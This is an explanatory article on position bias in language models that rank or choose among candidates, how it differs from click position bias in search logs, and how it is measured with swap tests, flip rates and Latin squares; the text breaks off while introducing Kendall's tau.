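# Position bias in language models used for ranking and selection

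## What does it mean for a language model to favour a position?

A large language model can rank candidates or pick one, whether they are passages for a query, products for a customer, or CVs for a vacancy. Position bias is a model's systematic tendency to favour candidates at certain places in its prompt, regardless of their content. It differs from click position bias, which is people's tendency to look at and click whatever is highest on a page.

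Khan and L (2026), in *Maya a1*, tested Laya, a small model whose only job is to choose among listed options. Laya had to file a customer's message under "billing", "technical" or "other". The customer had written in Korean to book a quiet Japanese restaurant near Gangnam Station for a birthday, so only "other" was right. Khan and L ran the task three times, changing only the order of the categories, and Laya answered "billing", then "technical", then "other". Laya is weak in Korean, but reordering also changed its answer on 19.7% of the English questions in the same test, and on 25.8% of all questions.

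### From a set to a sequence

The candidates form a set, and a set has no first member. A prompt is a string of text, so something has to come first. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, write this step as a function φ that takes a question *q* and *K* candidates and lays them out in a line:

$$x_\pi = \phi(q, s_{\pi(1)}, s_{\pi(2)}, \dots, s_{\pi(K)})$$

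Here π is a permutation, one particular order of the candidates. Three candidates can be ordered in 6 ways, ten in 3,628,800, and twenty in more than two quintillion. Whoever builds the prompt picks one order, usually without thinking about it. In an agent, a program in which a model takes actions such as calling tools, the order tends to come from a tool registry or the layout of a page, as Huang, Teng and colleagues point out in *Consider, Then Choose* (2026). An update to either can change what the agent does, and anyone who controls the order can steer it.

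Inside the model, the string becomes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Position encoding marks where each token stands in the sequence. Most language models also use causal attention, which lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The model therefore processes the first CV in a list without information from any other CV, but can draw on the previous nine when it processes the tenth. Laya is an encoder, a type of network in which every token can draw on every other, so it does not use causal attention. Its answers still changed with the order, because position encoding is enough by itself to make order matter.

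### One at a time, in pairs, or all at once

*Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Bito, Ren and He, 2025) gives a typical listwise prompt, which covers the whole list in one call. The prompt contains five films that a user has watched, including *John Wick* and *WALL-E*, followed by five candidates, from *The Fast and the Furious* to *Goodfellas*, and an instruction to rank all five candidates.

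A pointwise prompt would contain only *Goodfellas* and the question of whether this user would like it. Ordinary software then sorts the films by the model's scores. A pairwise prompt contains two films and the question of which suits the user better, and a program combines the answers into a ranking. Five films make 10 pairs, and twenty make 190. Each pair can also be shown in two orders, so careful practice is to ask about it twice, once in each order.

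Some designs fall in between. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues, 2026) puts up to 20 passages into one prompt and obtains a separate grade from 0 to 3 for each. This is usually called batched pointwise scoring, which is slightly misleading because each grade depends on the whole prompt, including the other passages and their order.

### Reading the answer

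There are two ways to get a choice or a ranking out of the model. One is to let it write and then parse the text. Language models write one token at a time, so a written ranking builds up item by item, and each item depends on those already written:

$$P(r_1, \dots, r_K \mid \text{prompt}) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P(r_k \mid \text{prompt}, r_1, \dots, r_{k-1})$$

A different film in first place can therefore change everything ranked below it. Parsing can also fail, since a written ranking may omit or repeat a candidate, and a model told to answer by letter may write out the option instead. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) encountered this last problem with four models. They recovered the answers that exactly matched an option and excluded the remaining 0.1% to 3.2%.

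The other way is to read the model's probabilities instead of a written answer. Before a model emits a token, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program can look up the probabilities of "A", "B" and "C", rescale them to sum to one, and take the largest. In long numbered lists, an index such as 137 may span several tokens, so Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, add up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each index. Decision models, such as Laya, return a probability for each option directly and write no text. This class of product appeared in September 2026 with a hosted model named Jev.

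These two readings do not always agree. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (Du and Liu, 2026) cites earlier work on models trained to follow instructions, in which the most probable first letter often differed from the answer the model then wrote. The written answers also changed less when the options were reordered. A bias in the probabilities may therefore be smaller in the text, so a test should use the same reading as the real system. Du and Liu still use identifiers because a CV is too long for the model to repeat as its answer.

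### Order invariance

Let *s*(*a* | *x*, π) be the score that a model gives candidate *a* in context *x* when the list is in order π. The model is order-invariant if

$$s(a \mid x, \pi) = s(a \mid x, \pi') \quad \text{for every candidate } a \text{ and all orders } \pi, \pi'.$$

In *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) state this condition for probabilities, then work with a weaker one that only requires the top candidate to stay the same. If reversing the list lowers the winner's probability from 0.9 to 0.6 but it still wins, the model meets the weaker condition and fails the strict one. The change is harmless if only the winner counts, but not if a program forwards every candidate with a probability above 0.7.

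Li and colleagues set an even weaker standard, that accuracy over a whole dataset should be about the same whatever the order of the options. This is too weak for anyone who relies on individual decisions, because gains on some questions can offset losses on others. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite a study by Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares in which rotating the options changed 37.4% of answers on knowledge tests while overall accuracy stayed about the same.

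Invariance also doesn't guarantee a right answer. When Khan and L retrained Laya on examples with shuffled options and gave it the restaurant message again, it wrongly chose "technical" in all three orders.

### Position bias, order sensitivity, label bias and noise

Frohmann and colleagues split a candidate's score into an average over all orders and a remainder due to the order at hand. With one more term for chance, the split reads

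$$s(a \mid x, \pi) = \mu(a, x) + \delta(a, x, \pi) + \varepsilon$$

where μ is the average, δ is what this particular order adds or takes away, and ε varies between two runs of an identical prompt.

Order sensitivity means that δ is not always zero. Position bias is narrower and means that δ, averaged over many questions with the candidates in random places, is positive at some positions and negative at others. For example, Lin and colleagues listed 160 possible diagnoses for a patient and spread the correct ones evenly over the list. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, made 81% of its choices from the first fifth of the list.

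A model can be order-sensitive without such a pattern. Khan and L gave the retrained Laya 270 questions with twelve options each, in 24 random orders. The answer changed at least once on 10.7% of the questions, yet accuracy did not depend detectably on the right option's position. The order favoured different options on different questions. The model still had some preference for position, because when all twelve options carried the same description, the most likely position received 2.2 times the probability of the least likely. Liu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about their own model. They estimated its general preference for each position and divided it out, but the gap between its average and worst-case accuracy did not shrink. Most of δ in that model is probably specific to the question.

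The literature uses the term "position bias" loosely. Bito and colleagues apply it to any influence of input order, which includes order sensitivity. Changes in a model's decision should be counted by comparing the candidates it picks, not their positions. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) treats a decision as unchanged if the model picks the same candidate after that candidate has moved.

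Label bias, which many papers call token bias, is a preference for an identifier such as "A" or "1". It is easy to confuse with position bias because "A" nearly always comes first. Li and colleagues tested models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, putting the right answers at each option from "(A)" to "(D)" in turn. With five worked examples in the prompt, the small model Qwen3-1.7B lost 56.9 points when the right answer moved from "(A)" to "(B)", while GPT-5.2 varied by only 2.2 points across the four options. The letter and position changed together in this test, so the differences could come from label bias, position bias or both.

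Zheng, Zhou and colleagues separated the effect of an option's position from the effect of its letter in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023). They calculated the share of right answers GPT-3.5 recovered at each of the four options, and found a standard deviation of 5.5 points on MMLU. Randomly assigning the letters to positions barely changed this figure (5.1), but removing the letters and asking for the answer in full cut it to 1.0. The letters were therefore the main cause of the bias in GPT-3.5, although several open models of the time kept a marked bias without them.

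Lin and colleagues found the reverse in long lists. When they numbered the candidates backwards, the models still favoured those early in the list. Neither result may hold for other models, and a remedy for one bias may not affect the other. Khan and L trained a version of Laya in which all options share the same starting position. It showed almost no preference for particular positions, but it still favoured some letters over others.

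The rest of the prompt can also bias a model toward certain labels. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) made questions and answers out of random words, so guessing should score 25%. With the usual lettered options, all 13 models averaged at least 40%, because the worked examples in the prompt hinted at which letter or position was correct. When identical dashes replaced the letters and the models had to write the answer in full, several models' scores dropped close to 25%.

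An answer can also change because of noise, which can be detected by repeating an identical request. GPT-6 Luna, one of the models that Huang and colleagues tested, gives the same answer to a repeated request, so when shuffling the options changed 13.2% of its answers, the order caused those changes. Shuffling changed 5.3% of Jev's answers, but 0.9% still changed under a procedure that sends Jev exactly the same requests whatever order the options arrive in, so that 0.9% must be noise. A sound test therefore varies one thing at a time, as Mozo Quesada and colleagues did when they swapped the options, swapped the labels and repeated whole runs. Swapping two options changed between 0.0% and 72.6% of choices across their twelve models.

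Even a clean measurement of position bias is specific to the prompt used. Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, showed a small Gemma 4 model two documents that disagreed, for example one recommending "Agile" and the other "Waterfall". Fitch varied which document came first and which word the newer document recommended. Averaging over the four combinations cancels any preference for the word "Waterfall" itself, which belongs in μ. The model favoured the first document under all ten wordings of the prompt, but about five times as strongly under some as under others. The study is small, with 13 word pairs and one model, but it is reason enough to distrust a single figure for a model's position bias.

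### What pointwise scoring gives up

With one candidate in the prompt, there is nothing to reorder, so δ is zero by construction. However, each candidate then needs a separate call. A recruiter with 20 CVs pays for the model to process the same job posting 20 times, whereas a listwise prompt would include it once.

Pointwise scoring also loses the ability to compare candidates. In one task from *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?* (2026), a model must pick the tool with the median fee, which depends on the fees of the other tools. With fees of 10, 20 and 30, the answer is the tool costing 20. If the 30 is replaced with a 5, the answer becomes the tool costing 10, although the tools costing 10 and 20 have not changed. A pointwise scorer gives those two tools the same scores both times, so it must get at least one of the cases wrong. An order-invariant model could get both right,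 because its choice can still depend on which tools are in the list, though not on their order.

Most real tasks are less extreme than this, and the benefit of comparison varies. Frohmann and colleagues found that putting the passages in one prompt improved results when the passages had to support the answer to a question, but not when the task was to judge each passage's relevance to a query.

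## How does this differ from position bias in click data?

In click data, position bias is people's habit of clicking mostly near the top of the page, which search engineers wrote about long before anyone used language models for ranking. Search engines log which results their users click, and a ranker can train on those logs. Clicks cost almost nothing to collect, and they come from the people who use the ranker rather than from hired annotators. However, an item may have many clicks because it is good or because an earlier ranker put it first.

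### Why people click the top result

The usual model of a click is the examination hypothesis. A person clicks a result if they look at it and find it relevant. The chance of looking depends only on the rank *k*, and the chance of relevance depends only on the query *q* and the item *d*:

$$P(\text{click} \mid q, d, k) = \underbrace{P(\text{look} \mid k)}_{\theta_k} \times P(\text{relevant} \mid q, d)$$

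The first factor, θₖ, is the propensity of rank *k*. If half of all users look at rank 4, and 40% of users would find the item there relevant, then 20% click it.

Craswell, Taylor and colleagues (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, altered the rankings of a major search engine and recorded how the clicks changed. They compared four explanations. One was a simple decay of attention from rank to rank, and another was that some users click rank 1 whatever is there. Neither fitted the data well. The best explanation for the early ranks was the cascade model, in which users read from the top and leave at the first worthwhile result. If the result at rank *j* satisfies a user with probability *r<sub>j</sub>*, then

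$$P(\text{click at rank } k) = r_k \prod_{j<k} (1 - r_j)$$

If users read results from the top and click only the first one that satisfies them, three results that each satisfy half of the users who read them would get clicks from 50%, 25% and 12.5% of all users. If the first result satisfied 90% instead, the third would get clicks from only 2.5%, although its rank and relevance stay the same. The examination hypothesis can't explain this drop because it gives each rank a fixed probability of being examined.

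Click logs don't record where people look, so Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tracked students' eyes in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*. They got usable recordings from 29 students who used Google to answer ten questions, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is. The students looked at the first two results almost equally often but clicked the first far more. They had already looked at the second result before 57% of their clicks on the first, so they did not follow a strict cascade, in which a user decides whether to click each result before looking at the next. Attention also dropped after about the sixth result, where the students had to start scrolling.

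Students might have clicked the first result most because it was better, or because they trusted Google. To find out, the team ran a second round, with 16 usable recordings, using a proxy server that could reorder the results before the page reached the student. Some students got Google's own order, some got the top two results swapped, and some got all the results in reverse order. None of them suspected anything. Separate judges rated the relevance of each result's summary.

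On the unaltered pages, students who clicked just one of the top two results chose the first in 19 of 20 cases when the judges preferred it, and in 5 of 7 cases when the judges preferred the second. On the swapped pages, they chose the first in 10 of the 17 cases where the judges preferred the second. Joachims and colleagues named this tendency to favor the first result trust bias. The counts are tiny, and the students did respond to content, since reversing the order of the results moved the average click from rank 2.66 to rank 4.03.

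*In Google we trust*, a 2007 paper by Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, largely the same team, likewise reported that students favoured higher links even when the summaries were less relevant. *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, by Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, describes a 2016 repeat of the experiment with 25 students in Germany, which did not fully replicate the finding. Position still affected where the students looked more than relevance did, but relevance decided what they clicked. The evidence that rank determines what people see is therefore stronger than the evidence that people trust a high rank over their own judgment.

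### Dividing clicks by propensity

If the propensities are known, there is a neat correction. Let *o* be 1 if a user looked at an item and 0 if not, and let *r* be 1 if the item is relevant to that user. Under the examination hypothesis, a click is *c* = *o* × *r*. Divide it by the propensity and average over whether the user looks:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{c}{\theta_k}\right] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[o] \cdot r}{\theta_k} = \frac{\theta_k \cdot r}{\theta_k} = r$$

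The propensity cancels, leaving the relevance. This is inverse propensity scoring.

Suppose item A appears 100 times at a rank where everyone looks and gets 50 clicks. Item B appears 100 times at a rank where 20% of users look, so about 20 people see it, and 16 click. A has about three times as many raw clicks as B. Dividing each item's clicks by its propensity, the share of users who look at its rank, gives 50 / 1 = 50 for A and 16 / 0.2 = 80 for B.

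The correction makes the estimate noisier, since every click on B now counts as five. Chance alone would typically move B's raw count by 3 or 4 clicks, which shifts its corrected figure by about 18, compared with 5 for A. A common compromise is to set a minimum propensity. With a minimum of 0.25, B's figure becomes 64, which is too low on average but varies less.

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, turned this into a training method. For each clicked item *y*, they take the rank that the new ranker *S* would give it and divide by the propensity of the rank where the user clicked it. Training then minimises the average over *n* searches:

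$$\hat{R}(S) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{y \,:\, \text{clicked}} \frac{\text{rank}(y \mid S)}{\theta_{\text{rank shown}}}$$

Moving a clicked item up the ranking lowers the total, most of all when users clicked the item in a rarely seen position. The sum excludes items without a click, which is convenient because the user may have rejected them or never seen them.

They estimated the propensities on a live search engine for scientific articles. For a week, the engine swapped its top result with the result at a random rank from 1 to 21. If an article gets 10 clicks per 100 searches at the top and 3 at rank 8, then rank 8 has about 0.3 times the propensity of rank 1. The lowest estimate was about 0.12. They then trained one ranker with the correction and one without, mixed their results on the same page, and counted which ranker's results drew more clicks. The corrected ranker won on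 95 queries, lost on 60, and tied on 102. In simulations, the uncorrected ranker did better when clicks were scarce, but it barely improved with more clicks. The corrected ranker approached the quality of one trained on complete relevance labels.

Swapping results makes the page worse for some users, so later work has tried to estimate propensities without it. Ai, Bi and colleagues (2018), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Unbiased Propensity Estimation*, learn the propensities and the ranker together from ordinary clicks. Petrov, Murtagh and Nagesh (2025), in *LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data*, estimate propensities with the help of a language model. Their site, the travel marketplace Viator, shows products in a grid, where propensity doesn't simply decay with rank. They had GPT-4o-mini score each product's relevance to a search from 0 to 100, one product at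 a time, then compared clicks on products with the same score in different positions. If products scoring 80 get clicks 10% of the time in the first cell and 4% in the fifth, the fifth cell has a propensity of 0.4 relative to the first.

In the second row, the estimated propensity rose by about 10% from the third cell to the fourth, at the edge of the screen, which a decay by rank would miss. GPT-4o-mini scored one product per prompt, so a preference for certain positions in a list could not affect its scores. The method assumes that products with equal scores are equally relevant wherever they appear. If the site's ranker detects relevance that GPT-4o-mini misses, products near the top will be more relevant than their scores indicate, and the estimated propensities lower down will be too small. Simulations by Joachims and colleagues suggest that underestimating small propensities does more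 harm than overestimating them. Petrov and colleagues found nearly identical curves for high, middling and fair scores, which is reassuring, but they had not yet tested the resulting ranker on live traffic.

### When users trust the ranking

Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, list three assumptions behind the correction: the examination hypothesis must hold, the propensities must be known, and none of them may be zero. The last assumption fails when an item never appears on the page, because it then has no clicks to reweight. The alternative is to intervene in the live ranking and learn from how users react. Jagerman, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2019), in *To Model or to Intervene*, compared the two approaches and found that correcting logs could give the best ranker when bias and noise were low. Intervening performed better when they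 were high, but it requires control over what users see.

Trust bias breaks the first assumption. People who trust the ranking click some irrelevant results near the top, so the rank affects what they do after looking as well as whether they look. Let ε⁺ and ε⁻ be the probabilities that a user who looks at rank *k* clicks a relevant and an irrelevant item there, and let γ be the probability that the item is relevant. Then

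$$P(\text{click}) = \theta_k\left(\epsilon_k^+ \gamma + \epsilon_k^- (1-\gamma)\right) = \alpha_k \gamma + \beta_k$$

with α = θ(ε⁺ − ε⁻) and β = θε⁻, both at rank *k*.

Item A is at the rank where everyone looks. If users click every relevant result at that rank and 20% of the irrelevant ones, a completely irrelevant item there would get 20 clicks per 100 appearances. Its propensity is 1, so inverse propensity scoring leaves it at 20, ahead of an item further down that 15% of users would find relevant. Giving clicks at the top a smaller weight does not solve this, because the weight would have to be zero to remove the irrelevant item's 20 clicks and one to keep the correct 100 for an item that is relevant to everybody. Vardasbi and colleagues prove that no choice of weights works in general when trust varies by rank.

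Their remedy is an affine correction, which subtracts β before dividing by α. Item A's 50 clicks become (50 − 20) / 0.8 = 37.5. In experiments with simulated clicks, this brought rankers closer to the best possible one than reweighting did. Unlike reweighting, it requires an estimate of the rate of mistaken clicks at each rank. Mistaken clicks are much less of a problem if they are equally common at every rank. Joachims and colleagues showed that inverse propensity scoring then still puts rankers in the right order on average.

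### Comparing the two biases

Du and Liu call the bias in click logs "conceptually distinct" from the one in language models. The most basic difference is that click bias is a skew in users' behaviour, which a ranker can pick up only through its training data. A language model's own behaviour is skewed, so the bias shows up even in an offline test with no users.

The causes differ too. People miss items because they stop reading, don't scroll, or trust the top result. A language model receives every candidate in its prompt and processes them all. In the test by Lin and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B favoured the early diagnoses even though the later ones were also in its prompt.

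If nobody clicks the item at rank 30, there may be no evidence about its relevance, which statisticians would treat as missing data. Inverse propensity scoring compensates by giving more weight to the few observations from rank 30. But if a model ranks the thirtieth candidate last, that ranking is a judgment of the candidate, though it may be wrong. Judgments are missing only for items that the first-stage search never passed to the model.

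A tester can also rerun a model with one candidate moved and everything else held fixed. A person who has already seen a results page can't see it fresh in another order, so click studies have to compare different users and can only estimate averages. *Ranked by Position* (2026) put the same film in every position in the prompt while keeping the other candidates fixed. For irrelevant films, the average output rank differed by 3.09 places between the best and worst input positions. For a reranker designed to ignore position, the difference was 0.06. The test takes some computing time but doesn't require showing users shuffled pages.

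Such replays also show that the two biases need not have the same shape. Human attention mostly declines down the page. In *Ranked by Position*, irrelevant films did best a little after the start of the list, and worse in first place and at the end. Other models favour first place. When DeepSeek-R1 ranked musical instruments in *Reasoning to Rank* (2026), the right product did clearly better when it came first in the prompt than tenth or twentieth. A propensity curve from click data would therefore be a poor guide to a model's position bias, even as an approximation.

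The two are easy to confuse because they share vocabulary. For example, "exposure" in click research means that a user had the chance to see an item, while in language model research it can mean how often a candidate at a given place in the prompt reaches the top of the output. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026) treats this second kind of exposure separately from the consistency of the model's preferences, which matches the distinction between position bias and order sensitivity.

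### Why correcting the logs does not fix the model

The ranker that Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel trained scores each item from a list of features, independently of the other items, and then sorts by score, so the order in which it receives the items cannot affect the ranking. Du and Liu note that conventional recommendation models typically work this way. Position can bias such a ranker only through the clicks used to train it, so correcting the clicks is enough.

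In a listwise language model, position can introduce bias through the prompt as well as through click data, because the model's score for a candidate depends on the prompt's order π. Inverse propensity scoring only changes how much each training example counts, and its weighted sum doesn't compare the model's answers under different orders. Training can teach the model to favour early candidates even if every relevance label is correct. If the training prompts list candidates in the order of a reasonably good search engine, the relevant ones will tend to come early, so favouring early candidates can reduce the model's errors.

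An invented example shows how the two problems differ. Two equally good hotels, the Park and the Station, are each relevant to 40% of users. The first-stage search always lists the Park first in the language model's prompt, and the model ranks whichever hotel is listed first at the top in 70% of searches. All users look at the top result, and half also look at the second.

| Per 100 searches | Park | Station |
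|---|---|---|
| Clicks in top place | 28 | 12 |
| Clicks in second place | 6 | 14 |
| Total clicks | 34 | 26 |
| Total after dividing by propensity | 40 | 40 |

The correction works perfectly, so the hotels now have equal labels. The language model still puts the Park on top in 70% of searches, because the prompt still lists it first. Fixing that requires changing the model or its prompt, for example by shuffling the list. DebiasFirst, a training method for rerankers from *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026), adapts propensity weighting to the model's input instead of using it to correct labels from clicks.

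Conversely, a model that scores each hotel in a separate prompt isn't affected by the order of the hotels, but if it trains on the raw clicks, it will still learn the position bias in them and rank the Park higher.

### Where the two biases meet

The two biases can reinforce each other. In the hotel example, suppose the first-stage search retrains on the raw clicks. Because the Park beats the Station by 34 to 26, the search keeps listing the Park first. The language model then keeps favouring the Park, users keep seeing it on top, and the next log looks the same.

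Researchers have measured only some links in this loop. The effects of rank on what people look at and of prompt order on a model's ranking are well established. The live test on the scientific search engine also shows that a conventional ranker does worse when it trains on uncorrected clicks. Petrov and colleagues warn that new models may inherit and reinforce the biases of earlier ones. A language model fine-tuned on raw clicks would very likely do so, since it would learn from the same skewed labels, but none of the experiments above tests this directly.

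The studies above examined how users respond to results from Google or conventional rankers, not to lists ordered by a language model. But the students in the 2005 experiment responded to the order even though they did not know that anyone had rearranged their pages, so there is little reason to expect people to behave differently when a language model chooses the order.

Whether the feedback loop closes over many rounds is the least certain part. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) describes such a loop in recommendation generally, in which past recommendations shape the logged behaviour, the next model learns to recommend similar items, and popular items gain more than their share. An item's clicks also depend on whether it appeared beside strong or weak alternatives, which a correction for rank alone would miss. *EchoTrace* (2026)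 simulated repeated rounds with language-model recommenders, in which earlier recommendations could become part of a user's history. Signs of bias and hallucination generally persisted from round to round, though how they changed over the rounds varied between datasets. The simulation did not isolate the effect of candidate order in the prompt, so it makes a loop driven by position bias more plausible but does not demonstrate one.

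Some developers and attackers have a language model generate clicks in place of human users. *LLM4MEA* (2025), which uses such an agent to copy a recommender without access to its data, found that the agent's choices among unrelated items were spread unevenly over the positions in the list. The resulting log looks like click data, but its position bias comes from the model, so dividing the clicks by propensities measured on people would apply the wrong correction.

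To test the full loop directly, researchers could run two copies of the same recommender, shuffle the prompt in only one, and compare what users see after several rounds of retraining.

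## How is position bias in a model measured?

The basic test is to ask a model to choose between two candidates, then swap their order and ask again. Order decided the choice if the model picks the first-listed candidate both times, but not if it picks the same candidate both times.

### The swap test

A simple model of choice separates the effect of quality from the effect of position. Let *d* be how much better the model rates the first-listed candidate than the second, and let *c* be the pull of the first position. Then

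$$P(\text{pick first}) = \sigma(c + d), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Its input, *c* + *d*, is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of picking the first candidate to the chance of picking the second. If *c* is negative, the second position has the advantage.

Suppose *c* is 0.8 and A is better than B by 0.5. With A first, the model picks A with probability σ(0.8 + 0.5), or 79%. With B first, *d* is −0.5, so the model picks B with probability σ(0.8 − 0.5), or 57%, which leaves 43% for A. The more likely choice therefore depends on the order, as it does whenever |*d*| is smaller than |*c*|, because position then outweighs quality. If A were better by 1, it would be the more likely choice in both orders, with a probability of 86% when it is first and 55% when it is second.

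The log-odds in favour of A are 1.3 when A comes first and −0.3 when it comes second. Their average, *d*, is 0.5, and half the gap between them, *c*, is 0.8. Averaging the two probabilities is less exact, because it gives 61%, whereas a model with no position bias would pick A 62% of the time.

That small error becomes large when *c* is large. *OSCAR* (2026) fits this kind of model to judges, which are language models that compare other models' answers. In one example, the judge's true sensitivity to quality is 1. If the fit leaves out position, the estimated sensitivity falls to 0.08 as the pull of position rises from 0 to 4. A strongly biased judge can therefore appear unable to tell good answers from bad.

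Some judges answer in words, such as "A slightly better". *The Format is the Filter* (2026) converts these verdicts to scores from −2 to 2 and applies the same arithmetic. If A scores +2 when shown first and B scores +1 when shown first, A's advantage in quality is (2 − 1) / 2 = 0.5 and the bias toward the first position is (2 + 1) / 2 = 1.5. These estimates can be wrong near the ends of the scale because no verdict can exceed 2.

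*DIAL* (2026) traces the idea to a 1977 paper by Davidson and Beaver, and works out when a set of comparisons can separate *c* from quality. Comparing every pair in both orders is enough, but not always necessary. If A comes first against B, B first against C, and C first against A, the three quality differences cancel out and the three log-odds add up to 3*c*. But if a new system's answer comes before an old one's in every comparison, no number of comparisons can show whether the new answer wins because of its quality or its position.

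This assumes that *c* is the same for every pair, which is often false. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) used Jev, the hosted decision model, to compare pairs of statements in both orders. In one study the second-listed statement had an average advantage of 0.036 on the probability scale, and in another the average bias was 0.003. Yet swapping the order changed the winner in similar shares of pairs, 8.8% and 8.5%.

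Testing a model on two identical candidates is risky because the pull can vary from pair to pair. In principle, *d* is zero for such a pair, so any preference must come from position. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), DeepSeek and Claude judges declared every identical pair a tie, but order did affect their verdicts when only one of the two answers displayed citations.

### Estimating the bias from choices alone

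If a model returns only "A" or "B", a single pair gives no log-odds. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) therefore pools many choices between hotels. Each of 450 hotel pairs appears in four tasks, with freshly drawn prices and other details, and each task runs in both orders. Kireyev then fits a logistic regression in which *d* is a weighted sum of the differences in price, review score and other attributes, and *c* is the intercept. Because every task runs in both orders, *c* captures any constant preference for the first hotel, and that preference doesn't distort the weights.

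The regression fails for a model that always picks the first hotel, because its choices contain no information about its preferences. Kireyev therefore starts with a simpler measure, the first-shown rate, the share of choices that go to the first-listed hotel across both orders. Kireyev classifies a model as locked to a position if this rate is below 15% or above 85%, and five of the 28 models met that criterion.

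A model has a first-shown rate of 50% if it always chooses on the hotels' merits, but also if it chooses at random, or if it favours the first hotel in half of the tasks and the second in the other half. The rate is therefore useful for detecting extreme bias, but a rate of 50% doesn't show that a model is unbiased.

Measuring position bias also requires enough tasks to distinguish bias from chance. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. A split that uneven would happen by chance about 2% of the time. GPT-4.1-mini preferred the first answer on 17 of 29, or 59%, which is compatible with no bias. With 400 questions, 59% would be clear evidence of bias.

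Fitting a bias term can also make results less accurate. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) simulated an unbiased judge and used its verdicts to find the best candidates. A model with a bias term found 79% of them, compared with 86% for a model without one. When there are few comparisons, swapping every pair is better than relying on a regression to remove the bias.

### Accuracy and flips in longer lists

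With more than two candidates, each position *k* can have its own pull, *c<sub>k</sub>*. If *s<sub>a</sub>* is the quality of candidate *a*, the choice model becomes

$$P(\text{pick } a) = \frac{e^{\,s_a + c_{k(a)}}}{\sum_b e^{\,s_b + c_{k(b)}}}$$

where *k*(*a*) is the position of *a* in the prompt. Kireyev fits a model of this type to choices among three hotels. For longer lists, most researchers skip the fitting and count what happens when the order changes.

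When each question has a known right answer, Liu and colleagues recommend three measures. Average accuracy is the share of right answers across all questions and orders. Worst-case accuracy is the share of questions that the model gets right under every order. The flip rate is the share of pairs of orders that lead to different answers, averaged over questions.

Suppose a model answers four questions, each under four orders. It gets the first two questions right every time and the third right three times out of four. On the fourth, it is right once and picks a different wrong option each of the other times. Average accuracy is 12 out of 16, or 75%, but worst-case accuracy is 50%. Four orders make six pairs per question. The answers differ in none of the pairs for the first two questions, three for the third and all six for the fourth, so the flip rate is 9 out of 24, or 37.5%. A change from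 one wrong answer to another counts as a flip but doesn't affect accuracy.

Li and colleagues instead use the gap between a model's accuracy at the best and worst positions for the right answer. This gap measures position bias rather than order sensitivity. It can't be negative, so chance alone will push it above zero.

The flip rate depends on the candidates as well as the model. In the two-way model with *c* = 0.8, the likelier choice flips if the candidates differ by less than 0.8. That is 20% of pairs if the differences in a dataset are spread evenly between −4 and 4, and 80% if they are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The same model will therefore look far less stable on a dataset with many close pairs, so flip rates from different datasets are weak evidence of which model is more biased.

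Worst-case accuracy can fall sharply as more orders are tested. A model with an independent 1% chance of error under each order would get 96% of questions right in every order if there were 4 orders, but only 22% if there were 151. Liu and colleagues use as many orders as there are options, which makes long lists look worse. On MMLU-Pro, an exam with up to ten options per question, OpenAI's Decisions API had a flip rate of 37.9%, and its worst-case accuracy was 21.1 points below its average. On CLINC150, where the model sorts requests into 151 categories, the flip rate was only 13.5%, but the gap was 47.8 points. The flip rate isn't inflated by testing more orders, because it always compares two at a time.

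### Which orders to test

Long lists have too many orders to test them all, so a test needs a sample. A Latin square is an efficient one. With four candidates, it could be

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | A | B | C | D |
| Order 2 | B | C | D | A |
| Order 3 | C | D | A | B |
| Order 4 | D | A | B | C |

In a Latin square of orders, every candidate appears once in every position, so a candidate's quality can't be mistaken for an advantage of a position. With *K* candidates, this takes *K* orders, the fewest possible, instead of all *K*!.

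In this square, however, B comes directly after A in three of the four orders. If B benefits from following A, the test will barely detect it. Liu and colleagues also shuffle the columns, which gives candidates more varied neighbours and keeps the positions balanced.

Testing only a sample of the possible orders can overstate worst-case accuracy, because adding an order can reveal a failure on a question the model had previously got right but can't undo an earlier failure. Liu and colleagues measured the size of this error on 300 MMLU questions with four options each. The small open model Kev 9B got 65.3% right under all four orders of a Latin square, and 61.0% under all 24 possible orders. A random sample of orders doesn't systematically overstate or understate average accuracy or the flip rate.

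Random orders suit a system whose candidates arrive in no particular order. Frohmann and colleagues note that their shuffles represent ordinary variation, not a worst case. If a seller or an attacker can control the list, the tester should search for damaging orders, for example by putting each candidate first in turn.

Many rerankers split long lists across several prompts, such as 100 passages into five prompts of 20. Shuffling all 100 changes which passages share a prompt as well as their order, so the tester must shuffle only within each group of 20 to isolate the effect of order.

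### Comparing whole rankings

When the output is a ranking, the usual measure of stability is Kendall's tau. It takes every pair of candidates and checks whether two rankings put them the same way round:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in agreement} - \text{pairs in disagreement}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

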